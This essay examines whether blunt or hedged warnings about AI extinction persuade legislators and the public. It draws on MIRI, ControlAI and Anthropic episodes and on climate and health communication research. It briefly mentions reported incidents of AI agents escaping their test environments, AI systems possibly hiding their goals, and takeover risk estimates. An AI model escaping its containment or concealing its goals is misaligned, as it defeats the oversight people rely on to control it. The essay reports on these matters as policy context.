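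Politicians were much slower to sign a statement on extinction from AI than the public was to agree with one. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the US Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed one when the campaign group ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024. ControlAI then opened its own statement by citing the scientists and company heads who had endorsed the one-sentence statement of 2023. The 2023 statement may therefore have been most useful a year and a half after it came out, when campaigners needed authorities to quote.

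### A veto in California

SB 1047 took the cautious approach. In the post that MIRI published, Soares says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. By his account, the first drafts had very little force and the legislature removed most of that. The bill passed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

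One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that his advice had been dead wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it. Soares concluded instead that politicians had not understood what the bill was for. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares asked why people would propose annual reports if they really thought everyone was going to die.

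| Version of the bill | If SB 1047 was too controversial | If SB 1047 was too mild |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Newsom signs it | It fails, or becomes law and changes little |
| As written | Newsom vetoes it | Newsom vetoes it |
| Openly about extinction | It fails by more | It fails after a better debate, or passes |

Only the outcome in the middle row, the veto, happened, and both explanations predict it. If the veto was equally likely under each, it gives no reason to favour one over the other. Soares writes that the evidence didn't distinguish between his view and his friend's. The two also define success differently. The friend wanted a law, while Soares would have accepted a defeat that left more people talking about extinction.

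In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on making companies disclose their safety practices. This is a little more evidence for the drafter's view that a milder bill could pass, but AI had advanced a good deal by then, and the governor had other reasons to want a law. Soares could also repeat his complaint that mild laws don't address superintelligence.

His own evidence also has a gap. Cruz and Vance are Republicans in Washington who had no vote on the California bill, which Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed. Their remarks show how two national politicians talked about regulation in general. To learn why the bill failed, one would need to know what Newsom and his advisers thought it was for, and whether a paragraph about extinction would have changed their minds.

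### MIRI's book

MIRI took the opposite approach. Under the blunt strategy it announced in 2024, it stopped adjusting its message to what officials might find acceptable. The main product of that strategy is Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. However, Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications but was writing for himself, says that for more than 20 years the organisation has been extremely careful to publish nothing that might help people build powerful AI sooner. He calls this one of the most annoying constraints on everything he has written in 13 years there. MIRI's staff evidently take Karnofsky's worry about speeding up the race seriously, but they don't think it is a reason to be quiet about extinction.

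Before publication, Soares and his colleagues sent the book to people who might endorse it. He describes who answered in the post that MIRI published.

| Whom they approached | What happened |
|---|---|
| Famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| A group of media personalities | They said they don't really endorse books, but many offered interviews |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
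| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised it privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
| People with a distant personal connection, such as Ben Bernanke | Most endorsed it |

The response from the national security professionals is the most impressive, because Soares thinks he has counted everyone he asked. He had expected a much weaker response. But the authors chose whom to approach, so the seven weren't a random sample of their profession. Even if they had been, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent.

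The other groups show how much selection there was. A reader who sees only the back cover doesn't learn that most people in AI, the group a legislator would be most likely to call, said nothing. Soares admits to this filtering, and says his team tried to keep a table of all its attempts but it soon became chaotic. He can't remember any approach through a distant connection that failed, but thinks there were probably a few.

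Endorsing the book also needn't mean agreeing with its title. Soares reproduces several endorsements in the book's online supplement. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the president on national security, comes closest to the book's view, calling it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommends its account of risks that AI "could pose". Suzanne Spaulding, once a senior homeland security official, says that the issue demands attention. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but says that this may be a failure of imagination on his part and that the book's proposals deserve serious consideration.

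Shanahan rejected the main claim but still treated the people who made it as worth listening to, which may be the best result for bluntness in the whole episode. Someone who feared that bluntness would damage their credibility would not expect that reaction. The drafter of SB 1047 who had disagreed with Soares also changed their mind a little, saying after seeing them come in that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington would accept.

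The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, but Soares had asked readers who shared his worry to order early because a high place on the list would attract attention. Some of the sales therefore reflect how well MIRI organised its existing supporters.

The more hostile responses came from people who know the field. The founders of Mechanize attacked the argument at length. Amodei began his January 2026 essay by criticising what Bensinger took to be the authors' position. Bensinger says Amodei misdescribed that position, called people who hold it "quasi-religious" and didn't name them, so readers couldn't check his description.

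Bensinger's response to a short sceptical review by the philosopher Will MacAskill shows how easily a moderate position can be misread. Bensinger thought MacAskill was fairly content with how AI companies were behaving. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, told him this was wrong. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 per cent, considered that risk far too high, and thought the companies reckless. The review itself called the risk "enormously important". Shlegeris blamed a habit at MIRI of hearing "this will probably be fine" as "this is guaranteed to be fine". A defender of bluntness could instead blame the review, because if a professional who had followed the subject for years missed how worried MacAskill was, a busy legislator probably would too.

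### Briefings in Westminster

ControlAI has collected the best data of any blunt campaign. Its staff had no contacts in the British Parliament when they started. García Martínez counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She spoke to lawmakers themselves in 126 of them and only to their staff in the rest. Most of the lawmakers were MPs or members of the House of Lords, and about a fifth sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

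When García Martínez first showed the campaign's statement to MPs and their aides, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers had signed it by February, and lgonza reports a total of 125 by 5 May 2026. García Martínez now asks how many people feedback comes from before she acts on it, and she wants much more evidence before changing a core message than a minor one.

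The statement is less blunt than its reputation suggests, though. Its sentence on extinction reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, but doesn't say that the signatory agrees. The statement then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. An MP could sign all of this with no opinion on whether AI will kill everyone, and could defend it to a sceptical colleague by pointing to the people quoted. So the campaign shows that lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction, which is still more than the aides expected.

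The success rate also rose over time. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reported that one lawmaker in three had signed after the first 70 or so briefings. A year later lgonza put the rate at about 48.5 per cent of those who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting. If the two figures count people in the same way, roughly six in ten of the later meetings produced a signature. The statement contained the word "extinction" throughout, so bluntness can't explain the rise. García Martínez thinks support began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 people had signed, because lawmakers introduced her to their colleagues and signing no longer carried much risk.

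To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and a co-writer compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and placed it at or near the top for speed. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. By their figures, however, ControlAI was not the fastest at winning over MPs. About half of its 93 signatories at Westminster were MPs, or some 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, got 87 in one year. But most MPs already had an opinion on the subject when those campaigns began, whereas ControlAI had to explain what superintelligence was, with about three people working on Parliament.

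These numbers don't show that a blunt briefing works better than a hedged one, because no lawmakers heard a milder version. About 91 per cent of the country's parliamentarians have not signed, and those who accepted a meeting may have been more worried or curious than those who ignored the email. Some may have signed because the request was reasonable and the visitors were pleasant (one of García Martínez's lessons is to accept a lawmaker's offer of coffee). ControlAI doesn't report what lawmakers believed before and after the briefings, so we can't tell whether their views changed.

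She learned another lesson from a lawmaker who interrupted her to ask for something practical, because awareness alone was no help. She now mentions possible next steps earlier. Her experience fits the gap between worry and action in the public surveys, and suggests that some blunt warnings fail because they don't include a request.

In September 2026 the campaign made a much bolder request, for a ban on superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to that effect, drafted by ControlAI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Bills of this kind very rarely become law. Still, ControlAI had moved from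 a modest request to a drastic one in under two years without ever hiding the danger, which is close to Wildeford's advice to start with a small request.

The summer's news may also explain the 70 names. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the bill followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. García Martínez herself credits deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress with some of the change. When Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", he cited the government's own AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The campaigners had briefed his office, but he may well have reached the same view without them. He had also refused the ban, so politicians can evidently accept a frightening description of the danger and still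 reject the remedy campaigners propose.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Working in several countries could allow a comparison that isn't possible in Britain alone. If ControlAI used its present statement in one legislature and a version without "extinction" in another of similar size, the difference in signatures would be some evidence of the word's effect, though the two legislatures would also differ in other ways.

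### Accusations from both sides

Everything AI companies say about danger affects their business, a problem ControlAI doesn't have. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. This complicates Soares's claim that the mildness of SB 1047 caused the same suspicion, because Anthropic attracted it by sounding alarmed.

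In 2026 Bensinger made the opposite charge, that Anthropic's leaders say far too little about how dangerous their work is. He thinks they are careful "in exactly the wrong direction", because they worry about seeming alarmist when they should worry about any message that makes the situation sound normal.

A critic replied that Amodei had publicly given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that outsiders have no idea what this phrase means, that Amodei gave the number when an interviewer asked for it, and that Anthropic has never put such a warning on its front page. He wants to know what a company's average statement conveys, counting the statements it promotes most heavily for more, rather than whether it has ever said something frightening. Bensinger relied on examples, but researchers could measure this by collecting a year of a company's posts,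 weighting them by readership and asking strangers what danger each one describes.

In one of Bensinger's examples, Amodei told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard for policy to address, and that it might be best to approach them through more imminent risks that would serve as practice. This is the cautious strategy, but Amodei explained it openly and didn't hide the long-term risks, so the objection from honesty is weaker here than it is against a speaker who mentions only bioweapons. Bensinger objects mainly to the word "distant", because Amodei expected very powerful AI within a few years.

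The critic also argued that Anthropic sounds less alarmed than MIRI because its leaders are less alarmed. Bensinger replied that he had never asked them to call the situation hopeless. Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of Amodei's January essay gave Bensinger some support. Greenblatt thought people who skimmed the essay might not realise that Amodei saw a substantial chance of most humans dying. He also thought it wrongly implied that Anthropic had the technical problem under control. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised the same essay as a warning against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness.

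Sacks and Bensinger could both be partly right. Each compares Anthropic's words with his own estimate of the danger, so the same sentence can seem too frightening to Sacks and too soothing to Bensinger. Whether Amodei is being blunt depends on whether what he says matches what he believes, which neither of them can observe. A company might also exaggerate the risk that criminals will misuse AI, because it can sell safeguards against misuse, while playing down the risk of losing control of its own systems.

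Bensinger's campaign also had a downside, because the people he hoped to persuade spent much of the exchange discussing whether he was being fair. His first post sarcastically summarised the views of Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy, with his criticisms built into the description. He had written it as a reply to one person, then published it separately without the context. He chose this tone because, in his view, years of milder conversations had changed nothing. Readers took the post as a much harsher attack on effective altruism than he intended. He apologised for that and for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff in general, but he did not retract his claim about Anthropic.

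### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, his rivals were surprisingly friendly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to match the first of Amodei's proposals by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk agreed too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. A company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, since the agreement binds nobody until the others act.

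Trump answered that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and a state-backed Chinese newspaper said he had a Cold War mentality, according to the same report. Both governments therefore treated the essay as a move in their competition with each other. Karnofsky had warned that officials would hear warnings about AI this way, though here Amodei had raised the competition himself.

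Sacks, who had left his post by then, was no less critical. He told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he thought AI would end humanity, and that he should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it". Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* also quotes him as saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Taken literally, that is very close to what MIRI wants. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes Vice-President Vance making a similar point, telling AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. People who hear a blunt warning from somebody who is still building the technology naturally ask why he doesn't stop, which a professor giving the same warning wouldn't have to explain.

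Miotti, who runs ControlAI, criticised the essay for not going far enough. He argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide ban would address it. The essay's moderation therefore didn't satisfy people who wanted stronger measures or reassure people who wanted weaker ones.

Within two weeks, Amodei's opponents were criticising him over other people's views. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also accused the movement of caring about shrimp more than families and machine minds more than Americans, and mentioned veganism, abortion and the convicted fraudster Sam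 Bankman-Fried, but didn't directly connect Amodei with most of these things. Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term.

Wildeford's advice to ration odd opinions would not have prevented this spillover, because Amodei could not ration other people's opinions. Protecting Anthropic in advance would have meant asking thousands of strangers to stop writing about animal welfare, which they had good reasons to write about.

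The memo, though, probably had more to do with Amodei's identity and history than with the essay's bluntness. Altman, Hassabis and Musk took roughly the same position in calling for slower development, but Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism". Curi and Caputo's sources said that the president's allies saw him as an easy opponent because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. He had also already fallen out with the administration that year. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird".

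The White House also did more than its language suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomes a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported steps similar to his first proposal. Trump had agreed to both within weeks of rejecting his first essay. Amodei can't confidently claim the credit, because the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and other companies' pleas reached Washington in the same period.

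Both of Amodei's earlier accusers could find something to criticise in his November essay. He proposes laws that would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself, which Sacks would presumably dislike. He also writes that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Two months earlier, his colleague Hubinger had said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Both statements can be true, since somebody may still find a plan, but a person who read only the essay would be much less worried than one who also knew what Hubinger had said.

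### Why listeners discount what companies say

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. A company that is ahead may keep its lead if it persuades everyone to slow down, and a frightening warning about its product also advertises how powerful that product is. Quartz had already called Amodei's January essay a positioning statement as well as an assessment of threats.

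Companies also benefit from reassuring people, because investors and customers prefer a company that has its systems under control, and so do officials who would otherwise write new rules. Executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have as much to sell as Amodei does, and Curi and Caputo report that they are promoting a more positive message in the hope of winning over a public that has turned against AI.

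A listener who knows this can learn only a little from either kind of statement. The numbers in this table are invented, and the listener at first thinks the speaker is as likely as not to believe what they convey.

| What the speaker does | Chance of doing it if they believe it | Chance if they don't | Listener's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company warns of catastrophe | 80% | 60% | 57% |
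| Company says its systems are safe | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Professor with nothing to sell warns of catastrophe | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Company that warns of catastrophe lets in outside evaluators | 60% | 20% | 75% |

The company's warning is weak evidence because the company would often give one anyway. The professor's is stronger, although a professor can be sincere and wrong. A company gives listeners a better reason to believe it by letting in evaluators who might find something embarrassing than by publishing another essay. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to do this, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The evaluators can check the first claim, but the public mostly has to take his word for the second.

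It isn't clear that warnings helped Anthropic's business in 2026. According to the report on Sacks's interview, a slowdown could cut the cost of training new models but could also let rivals catch up. Investors had to consider both, along with a hostile White House. Nobody can know whether they would have thought more highly of the company if Amodei had kept quiet.

Some politicians think governments should act whether or not the companies mean their warnings. After Coxon's resignation, the former British minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the head of the United Nations to ask for a treaty on superintelligence. He acknowledged that people were calling the warnings everything from a true account of the end of humanity to hype before a share sale, and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in", as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The companies need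 outside supervision if the danger is real, and also if they are inventing it to sell shares, because then they can't be trusted to supervise themselves.

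## Evidence from climate science, medicine and other fields

Climate scientists and doctors have been warning the public for much longer than AI researchers have, and far more experiments have tested how people respond to their warnings. Some of these experiments address questions that studies of AI messages left open, such as whether speakers lose trust by admitting uncertainty. The answers may not hold for AI, because AI researchers disagree about the chance of extinction, while nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Some of the researchers who warn of extinction are also building AI, whereas climate scientists don't sell the fuels that cause warming. Climate scientists can also show legislators decades of measurements, but AI researchers have no earlier case of the harm they fear to point to.

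### Scientists who take sides

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility. In the summer of 2014 they asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The researchers wrote posts with six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

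Dr Wilson's credibility didn't noticeably suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that readers became more suspicious only when he called for new nuclear power plants. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes the recommendation that didn't noticeably hurt his credibility as a widely accepted one, cutting carbon dioxide emissions. So readers seem to have objected to the nuclear policy rather than to a scientist recommending a policy.

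This fits evhub's view that a person can be blunt about the danger of AI without calling for a pause. A researcher might lose little credibility by saying that AI could kill everyone, but much more by demanding a worldwide halt if her audience dislikes that remedy. The experiment doesn't show whether people would react to a halt as they did to emissions cuts or as they did to nuclear plants. It also doesn't show how they would react to the warning about AI, because Dr Wilson was describing a danger that most of his colleagues accept.

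Kotcher told The Scientist, in *The Science of Science Advocacy*, that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for some kinds of advocacy. The study sampled 1,235 people, or about 200 for each post if the groups were equal. With groups that size, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a drop in credibility of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed a drop of 0.1. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

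Dr Wilson also had an easier task than most AI researchers, since nobody contradicted him. *Controversy matters*, which describes a similar experiment, acknowledges that its participants read only a short extract from an opinion piece, with no reply from the other side. A legislator who hears a warning about AI can easily find a well-known researcher who rejects it. Because Dr Wilson kept to his own subject, his case doesn't test the ControlAI writer's advice to stay quiet about unrelated politics.

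*Advocacy* distinguishes the public's trust in scientists from the trust of other scientists, and Kotcher's team measured only the public's. Losing the trust of other scientists may be the bigger worry in AI, where more researchers named hype than extinction as their main concern.

Scientists who keep their credibility may still not change anyone's mind. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans to read about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. The researchers had predicted that this would reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it didn't. The result weakens the argument, reported in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, that activism by scientists signals how urgent a problem is. But a protest by AI researchers might have more effect, because many Americans already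 had firm opinions about drilling, while fewer have thought much about superintelligence.

Most of this research doesn't test Soares's main claim about manner, which is that listeners copy a speaker's shame or conviction. *Narratives of hope and concern?* points out that researchers know less about how climate scientists' credibility changes when they express their own views and feelings.

### Admitting uncertainty

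The effect of hedging is much better studied outside AI. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one experiment, one group read an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the four online experiments and shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty.

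| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 | −0.03, could be chance |
| In words, as "could be higher or lower" | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A vague sentence about uncertainty reduced trust much more than a numerical range did. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make readers see the number as less certain. On the BBC site, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They recognised that the figure was uncertain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did.

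Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that the participants came from 12 countries, and that a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while vague wording lowered trust in both. This second study is large, but it isn't an independent check on the first because van der Bles worked on both.

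If a researcher tells a legislator "there is a serious but uncertain risk", that resembles the vague sentence, while "I'd put it between 5 and 20 per cent" resembles the range. These results suggest that a researcher who wants to hedge should use numbers. But they may not hold for forecasts, because van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, and they cite research suggesting that people intuitively distinguish uncertainty about such facts from uncertainty about the future. Statisticians can also calculate how far their unemployment figure is likely to be wrong. Nobody can do that for extinction, so a legislator who asks where the 5 and the 20 came from will learn that they are the researcher's judgement.

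*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers some experiments on forecasts. In one, people trusted scientists more when the scientists explained the limits of their earthquake risk estimate. In another, about climate change, giving a range increased trust, but the gain disappeared when the message added that other things were still unknown.

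The review covers 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants and sorts uncertainty into four kinds. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of uncertainty | How a speaker might express it about AI | Usual effect on trust, belief or willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: a range or probability | "I'd put the chance between 5 and 20 per cent." | Positive or none |
| Deficient: a known gap in knowledge | "We can't yet tell whether a system is hiding its goals." | Mixed |
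| Scientific: future findings may differ | "This is our best understanding today, and it may change." | Mixed, with few studies |
| Consensus: experts disagree | "Other researchers think the danger is negligible." | Negative or none |

Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the harmful effects and never had a positive overall effect. This is the finding that matters most for AI, because an AI researcher, unlike a climate scientist, can't truthfully say that nearly all of her colleagues agree with her. If she left out the disagreement, she would mislead the legislator, and he would probably discover it anyway. She could instead tell him what most of her colleagues do agree on. For example, most of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though many also thought people overstate them.

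Even strong agreement among experts doesn't persuade everyone. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment on environmental policy by Aklin and Urpelainen, in which participants read that, for example, 60, 80 or 98 per cent of experts agreed. Higher agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. A legislator who already thinks AI companies are working together to shut out competitors might react the same way to a letter with a thousand signatures.

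The review counts how often effects were statistically significant, which makes a tiny effect look as important as a large one. Many of the experiments were also small. Gustafson and Rice say that technical uncertainty never had a negative effect, but their list of results includes an exception. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, Johnson and Slovic found that giving a range made people trust the source more but consider it less expert. A researcher who gives a range for the probability of extinction might likewise seem more honest but less expert.

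Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled results from 43 articles and found that communicating uncertainty had small effects. Reporting disagreement made people's attitudes to the message less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations but had no clear effect on credibility. Giving ranges and probabilities also made attitudes slightly less favourable, though this result rests on only three comparisons. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations.

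The newest review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), covers only trust in the speaker. It combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on that trust. In 23 of the studies, it made no detectable difference. Only seven studies avoided major methodological problems, and they also showed no overall effect. Most of the 28 used fictional situations without a real speaker, whereas people listening to Altman or Hinton already have an opinion of him.

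A researcher who leaves out her doubts for fear of looking weak is probably worrying too much. Adding doubts to seem trustworthy probably gains her little, and she may lose a little trust if she expresses them vaguely. Neither effect is large enough to justify misrepresenting what she believes.

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite. The researcher is speaking to only one legislator, who could belong to either group.

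People's existing beliefs may affect how they respond to admissions of uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more when the evidence agreed with what people already believed. If that holds for AI, hedging about the risks would lose less trust among sceptical officials than among worried ones. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such difference between people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it, so the question remains open.

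### Frightening messages

Health campaigners have argued for more than 70 years about whether to frighten people. *Appeal to fear in health care* explains that in 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described three ways people may defend themselves against an alarming message: they stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or avoid the subject and play down the danger. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that institutions still disagree. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

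*How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes a theory, the extended parallel process model, that could explain why results vary. According to the model, people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it worries them, they then judge whether they can do anything effective about it. They try to deal with the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to deal with their fear, for example by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

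On this theory, softening "AI could kill everyone" to "AI might pose some risk" doesn't help a listener who feels helpless, because it makes the threat seem smaller without giving them anything to do. The researcher would do better to keep the warning and add a request, such as a vote for a particular bill. This fits what happened to García Martínez, whom a lawmaker interrupted to ask for something practical. The theory also suggests that blunt warnings suit legislators, who can introduce a law, better than voters, who can usually only ask for one.

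The evidence that frightening messages change attitudes is stronger than the evidence that they change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that such messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening material, and the same number got vaccinated in both cases. Surveys about AI show a similar gap between agreeing that extinction matters and doing something about it.

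Some evidence favours hopeful messages. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing infectious disease persuaded people more than messages about the losses from not preventing it. This is only indirect evidence about warnings of death, because a message about a loss needn't be frightening. "Without the vaccine you may miss a week of work", for example, would scare few people. The finding therefore gives at most indirect support to the hopeful opening of "Pacing the Frontier", which Soares disliked.

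The largest difference from medicine is what the speaker can promise. A nurse who frightens a patient about tetanus can offer a vaccine that doctors have used for decades. An AI researcher has to persuade a legislator of an unprecedented danger and an untried remedy, and her colleagues disagree about both. If she says confidently that a halt would work, she may give him hope, but she would be overstating what she knows. She can still be definite about the next step by telling him which bill she supports and what it would and wouldn't prevent.

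### Radicals and moderates

An alignment researcher at OpenAI told Soares that radicals often damage their own causes. Social scientists have studied whether this happens in other movements. People who share the researcher's worry think that radicals make a whole movement look unreasonable, while others think that they make its moderates look reasonable by comparison.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found evidence for the second view in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and a preregistered one about climate change. People supported a moderate faction more when the same movement also had a radical one.

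If this applies to AI, MIRI's call for a worldwide halt may help people who ask only for safety testing. A cautious researcher would then have less reason to fear being harmed by what blunt colleagues say, and might even benefit from it. No single level of bluntness would be best for everyone, because the effect of a moderate request would depend on what other people were demanding.

But the study is about protest tactics, including violent ones. MIRI makes a drastic demand by ordinary means, such as books and meetings with officials, and people may react differently to an extreme demand than to extreme behaviour. Experimenters can also make clear which faction is which, but political opponents have good reason to blur the difference, as they did in the memo attacking Amodei.

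The effect would also matter little to Soares, because he expects almost nothing from mild measures. People who think such measures would help a lot have more reason to welcome MIRI's bluntness, even if they would never speak that way themselves.

### When scientists turn out to be wrong

Most experiments end before participants learn whether the speaker was right, but Dries, McDowell and colleagues studied what happens to trust when the findings change. In *When evidence changes*, they showed 800 people a statement from a fictional health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust when the findings changed. Batteux and colleagues report a similar result in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government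 representative had said, people lost less trust in a representative who had expressed uncertainty.

In both experiments the speaker had been too reassuring, so the results apply most directly to an AI company that says its systems are safe. Someone who warns of extinction could make the opposite mistake of raising a false alarm, and people may judge that differently. They might forgive it more easily, since nobody was hurt, or less easily if acting on the warning had been expensive.

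Newspapers criticised NASA, the US space agency, over a false alarm in 1992. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes how the agency's scientists found high levels of a chlorine compound above the Arctic that January and announced in February that a major ozone hole could open in the spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. A Washington Times editorial called the announcement "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a Wall Street Journal writer called the episode a blow to the agency's credibility.

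NASA had hedged, saying only that a hole could develop, but this didn't protect it from hostile newspapers. The newspapers' reaction led NASA officials to say less, and a spokesman said that the agency would not put out another press release until it had a complete story. The reaction doesn't show how many ordinary readers lost trust in NASA. In the winter of 2010–11 a hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to those seen over Antarctica in some years.

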